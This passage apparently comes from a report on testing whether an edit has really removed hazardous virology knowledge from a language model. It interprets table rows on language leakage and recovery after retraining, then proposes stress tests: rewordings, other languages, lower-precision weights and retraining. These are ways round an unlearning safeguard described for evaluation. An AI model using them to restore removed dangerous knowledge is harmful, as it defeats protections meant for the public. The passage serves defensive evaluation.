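The second row shows that the edit mostly blocked answers in English, despite the apparent success in the first row. In the third, retraining raises the edited model's score by 24 points and the reference model's by only 5, so most of the recovery probably comes from knowledge the edit left behind. The last row shows little damage to related subjects, but the developer should also report vaccines separately, since a good score on ordinary virology could hide a failure there.

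A developer who relies on multiple-choice scores also needs to check written answers, since Seo and Kim's strongly edited models had mostly stopped giving them. The developer could also repeat the edit with random directions of the same size to see how much of the drop comes from general disruption.

Training a reference model is usually too expensive for a large system. A cheaper option is to plant invented facts in the model, as TOFU does, and use a copy from before the planting as the reference. This gives a clean test of the method, but knowledge from a few planted documents may be easier to remove than knowledge learned from thousands of sources. For the real target, the developer can still measure how much retraining restores the answers, and try rewordings, other languages and lower-precision weights. Failed attempts give only a lower bound on the effort an attacker would need.
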